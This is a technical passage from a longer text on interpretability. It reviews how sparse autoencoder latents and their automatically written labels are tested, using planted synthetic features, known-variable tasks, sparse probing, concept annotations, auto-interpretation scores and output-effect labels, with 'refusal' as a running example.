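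The mathematics restricts what a label can describe. A direction, as the table uses the term, has one meaningful end, so "refusal" can be a complete label. A signed axis has two ends, and which one counts as positive is arbitrary, so its label has to name both, as in "terse versus verbose". If only a subspace is determined, the individual components within it depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so a label for one of them doesn't describe anything fixed.

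| Method | What is undetermined | What breaks the tie | What a label may refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Sign; any rotation among components with equal variance | Clear differences in variance | A signed axis, or only a subspace where variances are equal |
| Classical factors | Any rotation | Nothing in the covariance; Varimax succeeds if the factors have heavy tails | Only a subspace; a signed axis after a justified Varimax rotation |
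| Independent components | Sign, scale, order; any rotation among Gaussian sources | Independence and non-Gaussian sources | A signed axis |
| Sparse coding with positive and negative coefficients | Sign, scale, order | Few active features in varied combinations | A signed axis |
| SAE with only positive activations | Order, and scale unless the design fixes it; activations may vary even for a fixed dictionary | Sparsity, low error and nearly perpendicular co-active latents | A direction if the conditions hold; otherwise perhaps only the subspace of latents that occur together |
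| Singular vectors of a weight matrix | Joint sign; joint rotation where singular values are equal | Clear differences between singular values | A pair of signed axes, one for input and one for output, or only a pair of subspaces |
| Factors UVᵀ or adapter BA | Any invertible matrix between the factors | Nothing in the product | Only the subspaces that the matrix reads from and writes to |
| Parameter subcomponents | Order, joint sign, division of scale between u and v | Few pieces needed per input, on varied inputs | The map uvᵀ, which links one signed input axis to one signed output axis |

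## Tests against a known answer

Because even a unique direction may have no human meaning, researchers also test these methods on cases where they already know the right answer. Some build artificial data from features they chose. Others use narrow tasks where earlier work has identified the variables inside a model, or text and images that people have labelled with concepts. Artificial data give the most certain answers but least resemble what is inside a language model.

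### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random positive strength. On average, 20 features were on at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their dictionary size and sparsity matched the data. No one knows the right value of either for a language model.

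For each planted feature, the recovery measure is the cosine between its direction and the closest decoder vector:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖).

A cosine of 1 is an exact match, and Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8 as one cut-off. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is below the cut-off. If the mixture is 4 to 3, the cosine with the stronger feature is exactly 0.8, so a latent can reach the cut-off while containing a good deal of another feature.

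Chance alone produces a recovery well above zero, because the measure takes the best of 3,200 candidates. In n dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at least t with a given feature with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). Among m random directions, the expected number that reach t is therefore at most m·exp(−nt²/2), which equals 1 at

t = √(2 ln m / n) = √(2 ln 3,200 / 100) ≈ 0.40.

This estimate is slightly too high. The exact distribution gives a typical best cosine of about 0.35, so an average recovery of 0.35 would be no better than that of random decoder vectors. If the directions were random, the probability that even one of the ten million pairs of features and latents would reach a cosine of 0.8 is less than one in a million.

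In the first version of the experiment, every feature was active equally often. Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, which keeps the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, found 3. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but the other three designs did not use it.

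An SAE can explain two-thirds of the variance with the wrong directions because a large dictionary can reconstruct data quite well from directions unrelated to the features. If the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of 0.35 with an activation vector, it explains 0.35² ≈ 12% of the vector's squared length. If each further choice explained the same share of what remained, 20 choices would explain more than 90%. The actual share is lower because later choices do somewhat worse than that and an SAE's simple encoder cannot search so thoroughly.

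In the second version, frequencies were long-tailed, as they seem to be in language models. The rarest features were active about three times in a million and the most common about 6% of the time. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE can miss the rarer half with almost no increase in its loss. It can miss a behaviour that rarely occurs in the training text for the same reason.

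Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's strong recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. On real language-model activations, TopK had no clear advantage over versions of itself with parts frozen at random values, so its success on the simplified data doesn't make it a safe choice for language models.

The planted features were independent, which is a simplification. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gave planted features some of the structure of real concepts. It used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 on at a time. About two-thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be on only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. Features with the same parent cannot be on together, and the rest are weakly correlated. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always has more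 features than an SAE has latents.

They pair latents with features one to one, so a single latent cannot count as the match for several features. They also treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision measures the specificity of this detector and recall its sensitivity, and with planted features researchers can measure both exactly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

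The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. A linear classifier could therefore detect the features almost perfectly, so the SAEs lost accuracy in how they divided the activations. The errors also depended on the sparsity target, which the analyst chooses. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed more latents to be active at once, recall rose and precision fell. If the same holds for a "refusal" latent, it may miss refusals in one SAE and respond to other things in another just because their sparsity targets differ.

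Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso connect this to earlier findings that SAEs exploit correlations by merging correlated features into one latent. An SAE could, for example, merge the features for refusals and harmful requests.

Better reconstruction can go with worse features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. They reconstructed the data better than any other design in the study but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Their thorough search apparently let them reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

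Synthetic tests have so far given conflicting results about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark with 20 active latents, and the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came last here, although it came first in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different measures and training settings, which may explain the reversal. These scores also can't be compared directly with those from the smaller experiment. Chance gives a best cosine of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions, so 0.32 indicates some learning, but the same score in 100 dimensions would indicate none.

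Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. The linear representation hypothesis is true by construction in synthetic data, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This presumption is reasonable but unproven, because real activations could be easier in some respects. When a feature is read by projecting onto its direction, the other active features interfere. This interference, relative to the feature's own strength, is roughly √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 in the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues and √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 in the larger benchmark. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a language model. A language model could also learn to separate the directions of features that often occur together.

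A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one. It shows that a design can find linear features if they exist, but it is no evidence that a language model represents refusal as such a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model.

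### Tasks whose variables are known

Board games were an early way to test SAEs on a trained network against a partly known answer. The moves of a chess game determine the position, so a researcher can tell at any point whether there is a knight on f3. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE latents from board-game models with features of the board and simple strategic configurations, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

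Makelov and colleagues object that a model may not compute with the concepts that make sense to people. For instance, a game model might track "a piece of the player to move" while the researcher looks for "a white piece". Each description can be worked out from the other by knowing whose turn it is, but a latent for the first would look like a poor detector of the second. A bad match could therefore mean either that the SAE lost the information or that it kept the information but divided it differently.

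To separate the two, Makelov and colleagues chose a task that earlier researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved, which are the parts of the model that move information between tokens, and three variables those heads use: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which name comes first.

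Makelov and colleagues then built a dictionary with the help of these labels. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

u(recipient = Mary) = E[a | recipient = Mary] − E[a].

They did the same for every value of the other variables and approximated each activation as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three variables. This supervised dictionary makes it simple to change one variable. For example, subtracting u(recipient = Mary) and adding u(recipient = Alice) changes the recipient from Mary to Alice. The edit is accurate if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from the sentence about Alice.

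Makelov and colleagues ran a series of tests on the SAEs, with progressively stricter requirements for individual latents. They first replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the preference then disappears, the reconstruction contained the information needed for the task. Neither test depends on how the SAE divides that information among its latents.

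The next tests do depend on it. Both edited a variable by removing one latent and adding another. The first test used whichever latents brought the activation closest to the target, while the second used the latents with the highest F1 for the old and new values of the variable. Suppose one latent is active when Mary is the recipient and comes first, and another when she is the recipient and comes second. If the two cases are equally common, each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "the recipient is Mary", so its F1 is only 0.67. Yet together the two latents fully capture whether Mary is the recipient, and swapping the right one makes a clean edit.

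| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Even the supervised dictionary cannot edit the variable | These activations don't contain the variable in linear form, or the researchers chose the wrong variables |
| The supervised dictionary works, but the SAE's reconstruction does not support the task | The SAE has lost the information |
| The reconstruction works and so does a swap of freely chosen latents, but not a swap of the best-matching ones | The SAE has kept the information and divided it differently |
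| The reconstruction works, but no swap of a few latents does | The information is spread over many latents or mixed with other variables |

A swap can also succeed for a bad reason. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order. Each sentence would then activate a single latent, and replacing it would change the recipient correctly while overwriting everything else. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The contribution of latent i, with activation fᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, is

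weight(i) = (fᵢdᵢ) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and b its constant part. The weights of all active latents add up to 1, so an edit of one variable that removes a weight close to 1 has replaced nearly the whole activation.

SAEs trained on ordinary web text did poorly even on the first tests, so their reconstructions had lost information that the task needs. Makelov and colleagues suggest that web text is a poor fit for such a specific task. Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the necessary information but gave poor control, and swapping more latents helped only slightly. TopK SAEs and another newer design came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the experimenters could choose latents regardless of what the latents seemed to represent. An SAE with decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values did much worse, which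 suggests that training had found something useful for this task.

The failure of the web-text SAEs suggests that when no latent in a general-purpose dictionary matches a behaviour, the model may still represent that behaviour in a form that an SAE trained on more relevant text could find.

The supervised dictionary is only a well-supported hypothesis. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of variables was crucial to its success, and they note that many others are imaginable. Their tests show that these three variables are enough to control the model on this task, but don't rule out other equally good descriptions of the model. The task's sentences also follow a rigid template. For an open-ended behaviour such as refusal, researchers would first have to find the relevant variables without using an SAE, which takes considerable work even for simple tasks.

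### The best of many latents

Human annotations are easier to obtain than a map of a model's internal variables. If people have marked which texts are in French or which reviews are positive, researchers can look for latents that distinguish the marked examples from the rest. In sparse probing, they rank latents by how much their average activation differs between marked and unmarked examples, train a simple classifier on the top k, and measure its accuracy. With k = 1, the accuracy measures how well a single latent can stand for the concept.

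With tens of thousands of candidates, the best latent can look informative when none of them is. Suppose there are 200 examples, half positive and half negative, and each latent is active on a random half of them. The accuracy of a latent as a detector then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035. For the best of m such latents, the same approximation as for the cosines gives

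0.5 + 0.035 · √(2 ln m),

which is about 0.67 for the 73,728 latents of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. This again overestimates slightly, and the typical value is about 65%. An analyst who saw only the winner might well label it. The effect depends on how often the latents are active. If each is active on only 1% of the examples, the best of them typically reaches about 53.5%.

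Testing the latent on held-out examples, which played no part in choosing it, shows whether it scored well by luck. An irrelevant latent's accuracy falls back to about 50% on these examples. Likewise, the prompts used to find a "refusal" latent in a dictionary can't also serve as evidence for its label.

A large dictionary has another advantage that held-out data do not remove. If French and English texts have different average activations, the difference between those averages is a direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions in that space has a cosine of about 0.09 with this difference. A latent that measures activations along that direction will therefore distinguish the languages slightly, even on new examples. Korznikov and colleagues accordingly warn that dictionary size alone can inflate sparse probing scores. To find out how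 much of a score depends on training, researchers need to run the same search on an untrained dictionary.

Planted features can show whether sparse probing measures what it should. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features and probed their latents for planted features and for logical combinations of them. The combinations imitate a concept such as "the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. For single features, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the true quality of the dictionary was 0.70 when the probe used one latent and 0.76 when it used four. For features too rare to be in the dictionaries, the correlations were weak, as they should be.

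Probing is therefore a fair way to rank dictionaries, but a high score doesn't show that a latent matches a feature. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single planted features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. One reason is that the classifier sets its own threshold for each latent. A "refusal" latent that is weakly active on half of all text can still score well, because the classifier learns to ignore weak activations. An analyst who checked all of the latent's activations would find the label wrong most of the time.

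In Chanin's audit, a standard benchmark also failed to give an ideal dictionary the top score. The benchmark trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as a set where every doctor is male, then removes the latents most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the ideal dictionary, whose latents were exactly the planted features. When the test removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, better dictionaries tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Without knowing the planted features, researchers could have taken these scores as evidence of good features.

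Annotated data also let researchers compare latents with a classifier trained on the full activations. Chanin cites earlier work in which plain logistic regression outperformed SAE-based probes even when training examples were few or some labels were wrong. If a linear classifier can detect a concept in the activations but no small set of latents can, the dictionary has lost the concept or split it across many latents.

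### Changing the annotated attribute

A latent that passes on held-out data may still respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, addressed this problem for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They matched latents to human annotations, such as the colours and patterns on birds in one collection of photographs and the objects in everyday scenes in another, and then edited the images so that a single attribute changed.

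The matching procedure treats each latent as on or off and computes its F1 for an attribute. A one-to-one match uses the latent with the highest F1. Because an SAE may split "striped belly" into several latents, the procedure also builds coalitions of up to three latents, and a coalition counts as active if any of its members is. To build one, it picks the latent that best fits the annotations, sets aside the images that latent covers, picks another for the remaining images, and stops when the combined F1 no longer improves. Coalitions consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did, which suggests that some of the poor one-to-one matches came from splitting rather than missing information.

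The F1 scores need a baseline because a latent that is active on every image has an F1 of 0.67 for an attribute that half of the images have, although it carries no information. Larger dictionaries also contain more matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtracted its score. Even the best of the trained SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on the image models' activations.

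To test the matches, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, such as the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from a scene and kept the rest. They checked the edits with an automatic classifier and by eye. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents matched to the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If "spotted" replaces "plain" and the matched latents follow perfectly, Δ_add is 1, Δ_rem is −1 and the score is 2. When an edit only removes an object, the maximum is 1. Latents that follow the background or the species don't change, so they contribute nothing. Klotz and colleagues also confirmed that latents matched to attributes they had left alone stayed stable.

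The matching and perturbation scores did not always agree. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, dictionaries with better coalition matches were no more likely to respond correctly to the edits, and those with better one-to-one matches were less likely to. Larger dictionaries apparently had more latents that coincided with an attribute in the photographs without depending on it. The dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents, so the problem could be worse at the larger sizes usual for language models, though this study didn't test that.

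The same logic applies to language, but behaviours are harder to edit. A researcher can change a prompt's topic directly, whereas a refusal is the model's response to the prompt. The closest equivalent is a pair of nearly identical prompts, only one of which the model refuses, with an output detector to confirm the difference. Like the prompts of Zhao and colleagues, the pairs must also separate refusal from harmfulness, since the two usually occur together.

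Annotations can only test for concepts that somebody thought to mark, and Klotz and colleagues point out that annotation errors carry over into both of their scores. The bird collection has 312 attributes, so matching up to three latents to each would cover at most 936 of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096. The remaining latents, at least 3,160 of them, might be noise, fragments of known concepts, or features of the model for which nobody has a word, and the annotations can't distinguish these possibilities.

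## Tests of written labels

People can annotate only a limited number of concepts, and an SAE can have millions of latents, so language models usually write the labels. One model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Another model uses only this description to predict which other texts activate the latent. The auto-interpretation score measures how good these predictions are. This method can score any latent that is active often enough, even if nobody has annotated a matching concept. But the score also depends on the two models and on the choice of texts.

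### From top examples to a score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 for individual neurons, and other researchers soon applied it to SAEs. An appendix by Cui and colleagues sets out one version. It takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, measures the latent's activation on every token, and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 sees five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, along with the numbers, and suggests when the latent is active. GPT-3.5 then reads five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, and predicts the activation on each token from the description alone. If a is the actual activation and s the predicted one, the simulation score is their correlation:

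r = cov(a, s) / (σₐσₛ).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 is the score expected by chance. The procedure skips any latent that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so a latent for a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one fragment in 2,500 gets no score.

Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a capable model, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Newer scores use simpler tasks. In detection, the second model decides whether a text activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. A label such as "legal documents" could score well on detection and badly on fuzzing, because it picks out the right texts without indicating which words matter. *Automatically Interpreting Millions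 of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied both to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B.

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical detection test on 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short label, such as "sentiment terms", from up to 15 of the texts that activated the latent most. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then judged 100 test texts, of which 50 activated the latent at various strengths and 50 were random texts that did not. The score is the accuracy of these judgements, which on a balanced test is

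accuracy = ½ · (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of active texts that the judge picks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inactive texts that it picks.

A typical SAE in the study averaged 0.90. With 100 test texts, a latent's score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a latent at 0.93 is not clearly better labelled than one at 0.87. Averages over hundreds of latents are more precise, but a high average doesn't necessarily reflect anything learned in training. SAEs with decoder vectors held close to random directions averaged 0.88, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs trained on untrained models.

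### Rare activity and balanced tests

Half of the texts in a balanced test activate the latent, whereas in ordinary text very few do. Suppose that a judge using the label picks 90% of the active texts and 10% of the inactive ones, which gives a score of 0.90, and that the latent is active on one text in 1,000. Out of a million texts, the judge picks 900 of the 1,000 active ones and 99,900 of the 999,000 inactive ones. The share of picked texts that activate the latent is

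900 / (900 + 99,900) ≈ 0.9%.

For every text that activates the latent, the label matches 111 that don't. Some of these errors may be the judge's mistakes, and the score does not distinguish them from errors caused by a bad label.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the picked texts to be right. Fifty inactive texts are far too few to measure such a rate, because even if the judge raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A researcher would need about 3,300 inactive texts with no false alarms to rule out a rate above 0.09%.

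The hit rate is evidence for specificity because it shows how many of the texts that activate the latent fit the label. A balanced test provides little evidence about sensitivity. For example, suppose refusals make up 1% of all texts, and a latent labelled "refusal" is active on only a tenth of them, the ones about weapons. Every active text fits the label, as do only 0.9% of the inactive ones. A faultless judge would score 0.995, even though the latent misses 90% of refusals. Most samples of 50 random inactive texts would contain no refusals, so the score would be 1.

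### Seven kinds of label ambiguity

The table uses the same imaginary setting to show how other faults affect the score. It assumes that the judge makes no errors and that 1% of texts are refusals.

| Fault in the label | Example | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Refusal", for a latent active only on refusals about weapons | About 1.00 |
| Too narrow | "Refusing to discuss weapons", for a latent active on all refusals, a tenth of which concern weapons | 0.55 |
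| True only at high activation | "Refusal", for a latent whose stronger half of activations are refusals and whose weaker half are other apologies | 0.75, or about 1.00 if the test uses only strong activations |
| Surface pattern instead of concept | "Refusal", for a latent active on the words "I'm sorry, but", which introduce a refusal 80% of the time | About 0.90 |
| Shared by many components | "Refusal", for five latents active on the same refusals but with different effects | About 1.00 for each |
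| Several labels needed | "Refusal", for a latent active on refusals 60% of the time and on recipes 40% of the time | About 0.80 |
| Fits the inputs but not the effect on outputs | "Refusal", for a latent that is active during refusals but makes answers longer when amplified | About 1.00 |

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), one latent was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" received a high score. The paper warns that such overly broad labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also find that automatic labels tend to be too broad. Instead of random texts that don't activate the latent, they use ones that closely resemble the texts that do. For the "stop" latent,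 such a text might be "we stopped at the shop", which fits the broad label but doesn't activate the latent.

Labels can be too narrow when the top examples share something incidental. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. As Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same component. The top examples from one dataset may be so similar that a reader finds a convincing theme and has no reason to suspect they would find a different one in another dataset. Testing the label on texts from the same dataset will often confirm the first theme.

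The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was also faintly active on other landmarks, so its label is accurate mainly at high activation. One precaution is to sample texts at all activation strengths, both when writing a label and when testing it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with two language models, each of which tests the labels that the other wrote. To label a latent, a model sees up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The test uses different articles, with up to 50 texts that activate the latent, drawn from across the range, and 50 random texts that don't. A harder version uses inactive texts on which a latent with a similar decoder vector is active.

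Surface patterns are particularly hard to distinguish from concepts when the label names a behaviour. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) considers behaviours that can be expressed in many ways but usually come with the same few words. In a simplified model of this case, a sparse code can keep the part of the activation that represents the words and suppress the more varied remainder. For example, reasoning often comes with "first" and "therefore", so a latent that responds to those words would look like a reasoning latent in ordinary text. A researcher can test this by adding the words to text without reasoning and removing them from text with reasoning. The equivalent test for refusal would use apologies that aren't part of a refusal, and refusals without an apology. The detector should not rely on stock phrases either, or it would make the same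 mistakes as the latent.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often different latents share a label, using labels that human experts wrote for 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents in 18 layers. Knowing a latent's label narrowed its identity to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because they pool two models and many layers. Two latents in different layers can correctly share a label if both represent plural nouns, and adding the layer to the label would tell them apart. But the experts' notes show that some labels hid differences. For example, one latent labelled "plural nouns" was active in algebra and another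 in scientific texts.

A high detection score cannot rule out a shared label, because the test never compares the latent with its neighbours. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a latent f and each of k other latents g that are active on similar texts, the judge sees a text t⁺ that activates f but not g, and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f. The score is

(1/k) Σ_g P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)],

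where J is the judge's estimate that a text activates f, given only f's label. A label that fits f and g equally well gets about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test costs about 32 times as much as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet run it. It would be useful for Phi-3 Mini, where five latents mediate refusal and could all receive the same label. If their labels stayed near 0.5, "refusal" would describe the group but not any one latent.

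A component with several unrelated meanings needs a longer description. Ma and colleagues report that a structured format for labels, and a procedure for writing them in that format, improve the descriptions. But adding alternatives to a label makes it less informative, and with enough of them it could fit any component. In the table's example, "refusals or recipes" would score almost 1, though people wouldn't normally call the combination a behaviour. A label should therefore count as a match for a behaviour only if that behaviour by itself accounts for most of the component's activity.

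### How stable the scores are

A score is useful for choosing a latent only if it doesn't depend much on incidental choices. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four such choices for about 250 latents in each of two models. They changed the collection of texts, the random sample of active texts, the model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. They summarise reliability with the intraclass correlation,

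ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance of the true differences between latents and σ²_within is the variance of one latent's score when a choice changes. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor and values above 0.75 as good. The estimates can fall slightly below zero when latents do not differ consistently at all.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
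|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample of active texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. The ranking of latents changed almost completely with a new random sample of texts. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Average scores hardly changed, though. In Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of texts.

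Low reliability can have more than one cause. If all latents had equally good labels, σ²_between would be zero, and so would the ICC, however precise the measurements were. A latent may also score differently on encyclopedia articles and computer code because it responds to something found mainly in one of them. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text. They used a single judge model and tested one layer of each model.

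An analyst who searches for a "refusal" latent by ranking thousands of scores may be choosing mostly by luck. Comparing labels from different runs doesn't solve the problem, because van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot. They recommend repeating the test with several random samples. They treat scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5, and a selection of top latents as unreliable if its overlap across samples is less than twice what chance would predict.

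### Sensitivity on newly written texts

Researchers can have a language model write rare cases instead of searching ordinary text for them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent, without a label, and asked for ten new ones like them. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts that activate the latent. When they added automatic labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

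In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts meant to activate them, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The share of such texts on which a latent is active is its sensitivity, and across all the latents tested, its correlation with the auto-interpretation score was only 0.24. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. A "refusal" latent could miss medical refusals in the same way if the dictionary had a separate latent for them.

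A latent could also appear insensitive because the new texts were poor imitations. Tian and colleagues tested this on latents with high auto-interpretation scores. Human raters compared single texts with examples that activated the latent, without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The low sensitivity scores therefore seem to reflect gaps in the latents.

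The published figures probably overstate sensitivity across the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active or that often stopped responding after the texts were shortened, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled. The test also measures sensitivity only to texts like the ones already found. If a latent is active only on refusals about weapons, the model would write more refusals about weapons, and the latent could score a perfect 1 even though the label "refusal" is too broad.

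A test of the label itself needs new texts written from the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write five sentences that should activate a component according to its description, and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the others. This rule is lenient, because a description passes even if the component responds to only one of the first five sentences and none of the others. A researcher could test "refusal" more strictly by requesting refusals on many topics, in many styles and without stock phrases, and reporting the share of each kind that activates the component.

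### Labels based on effects on the output

All the labels so far describe when a component is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that a component's role also depends on what it does to the output. In their example, a component is most active in texts about business competition, but its direction promotes words related to war. Either label alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the component promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

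They tried two ways to write labels from output effects. The cheaper one multiplies the component's direction v, after the model's usual normalisation, by the matrix W_U that converts final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v).

One method scores tokens as if the component's direction reached the output without any further processing, and a language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method runs the model on 32 random prompts, clamps the component to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Only the second intervenes on the model.

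To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified its component while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other components chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B's main activation stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels written from top examples, 57% with labels from the vocabulary scores and 55% with labels from the clamping method. Labels from top examples were generally better for predicting which inputs activate the component. For Gemma-2, combining both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

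Output labels are especially valuable for behavioural modes. They also helped find inputs that activate some "dead" latents, which had seemed never to activate. But a list of promoted tokens can also be ambiguous. A component that promotes "sorry" and "cannot" might produce refusals, or it might just make the model sound apologetic. A behaviour such as going back to correct an earlier step may have no characteristic tokens. For a "refusal" component, it is safest to write two labels, one for when it is active and one for what it changes, and to test them separately.

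### Scoring without a written label

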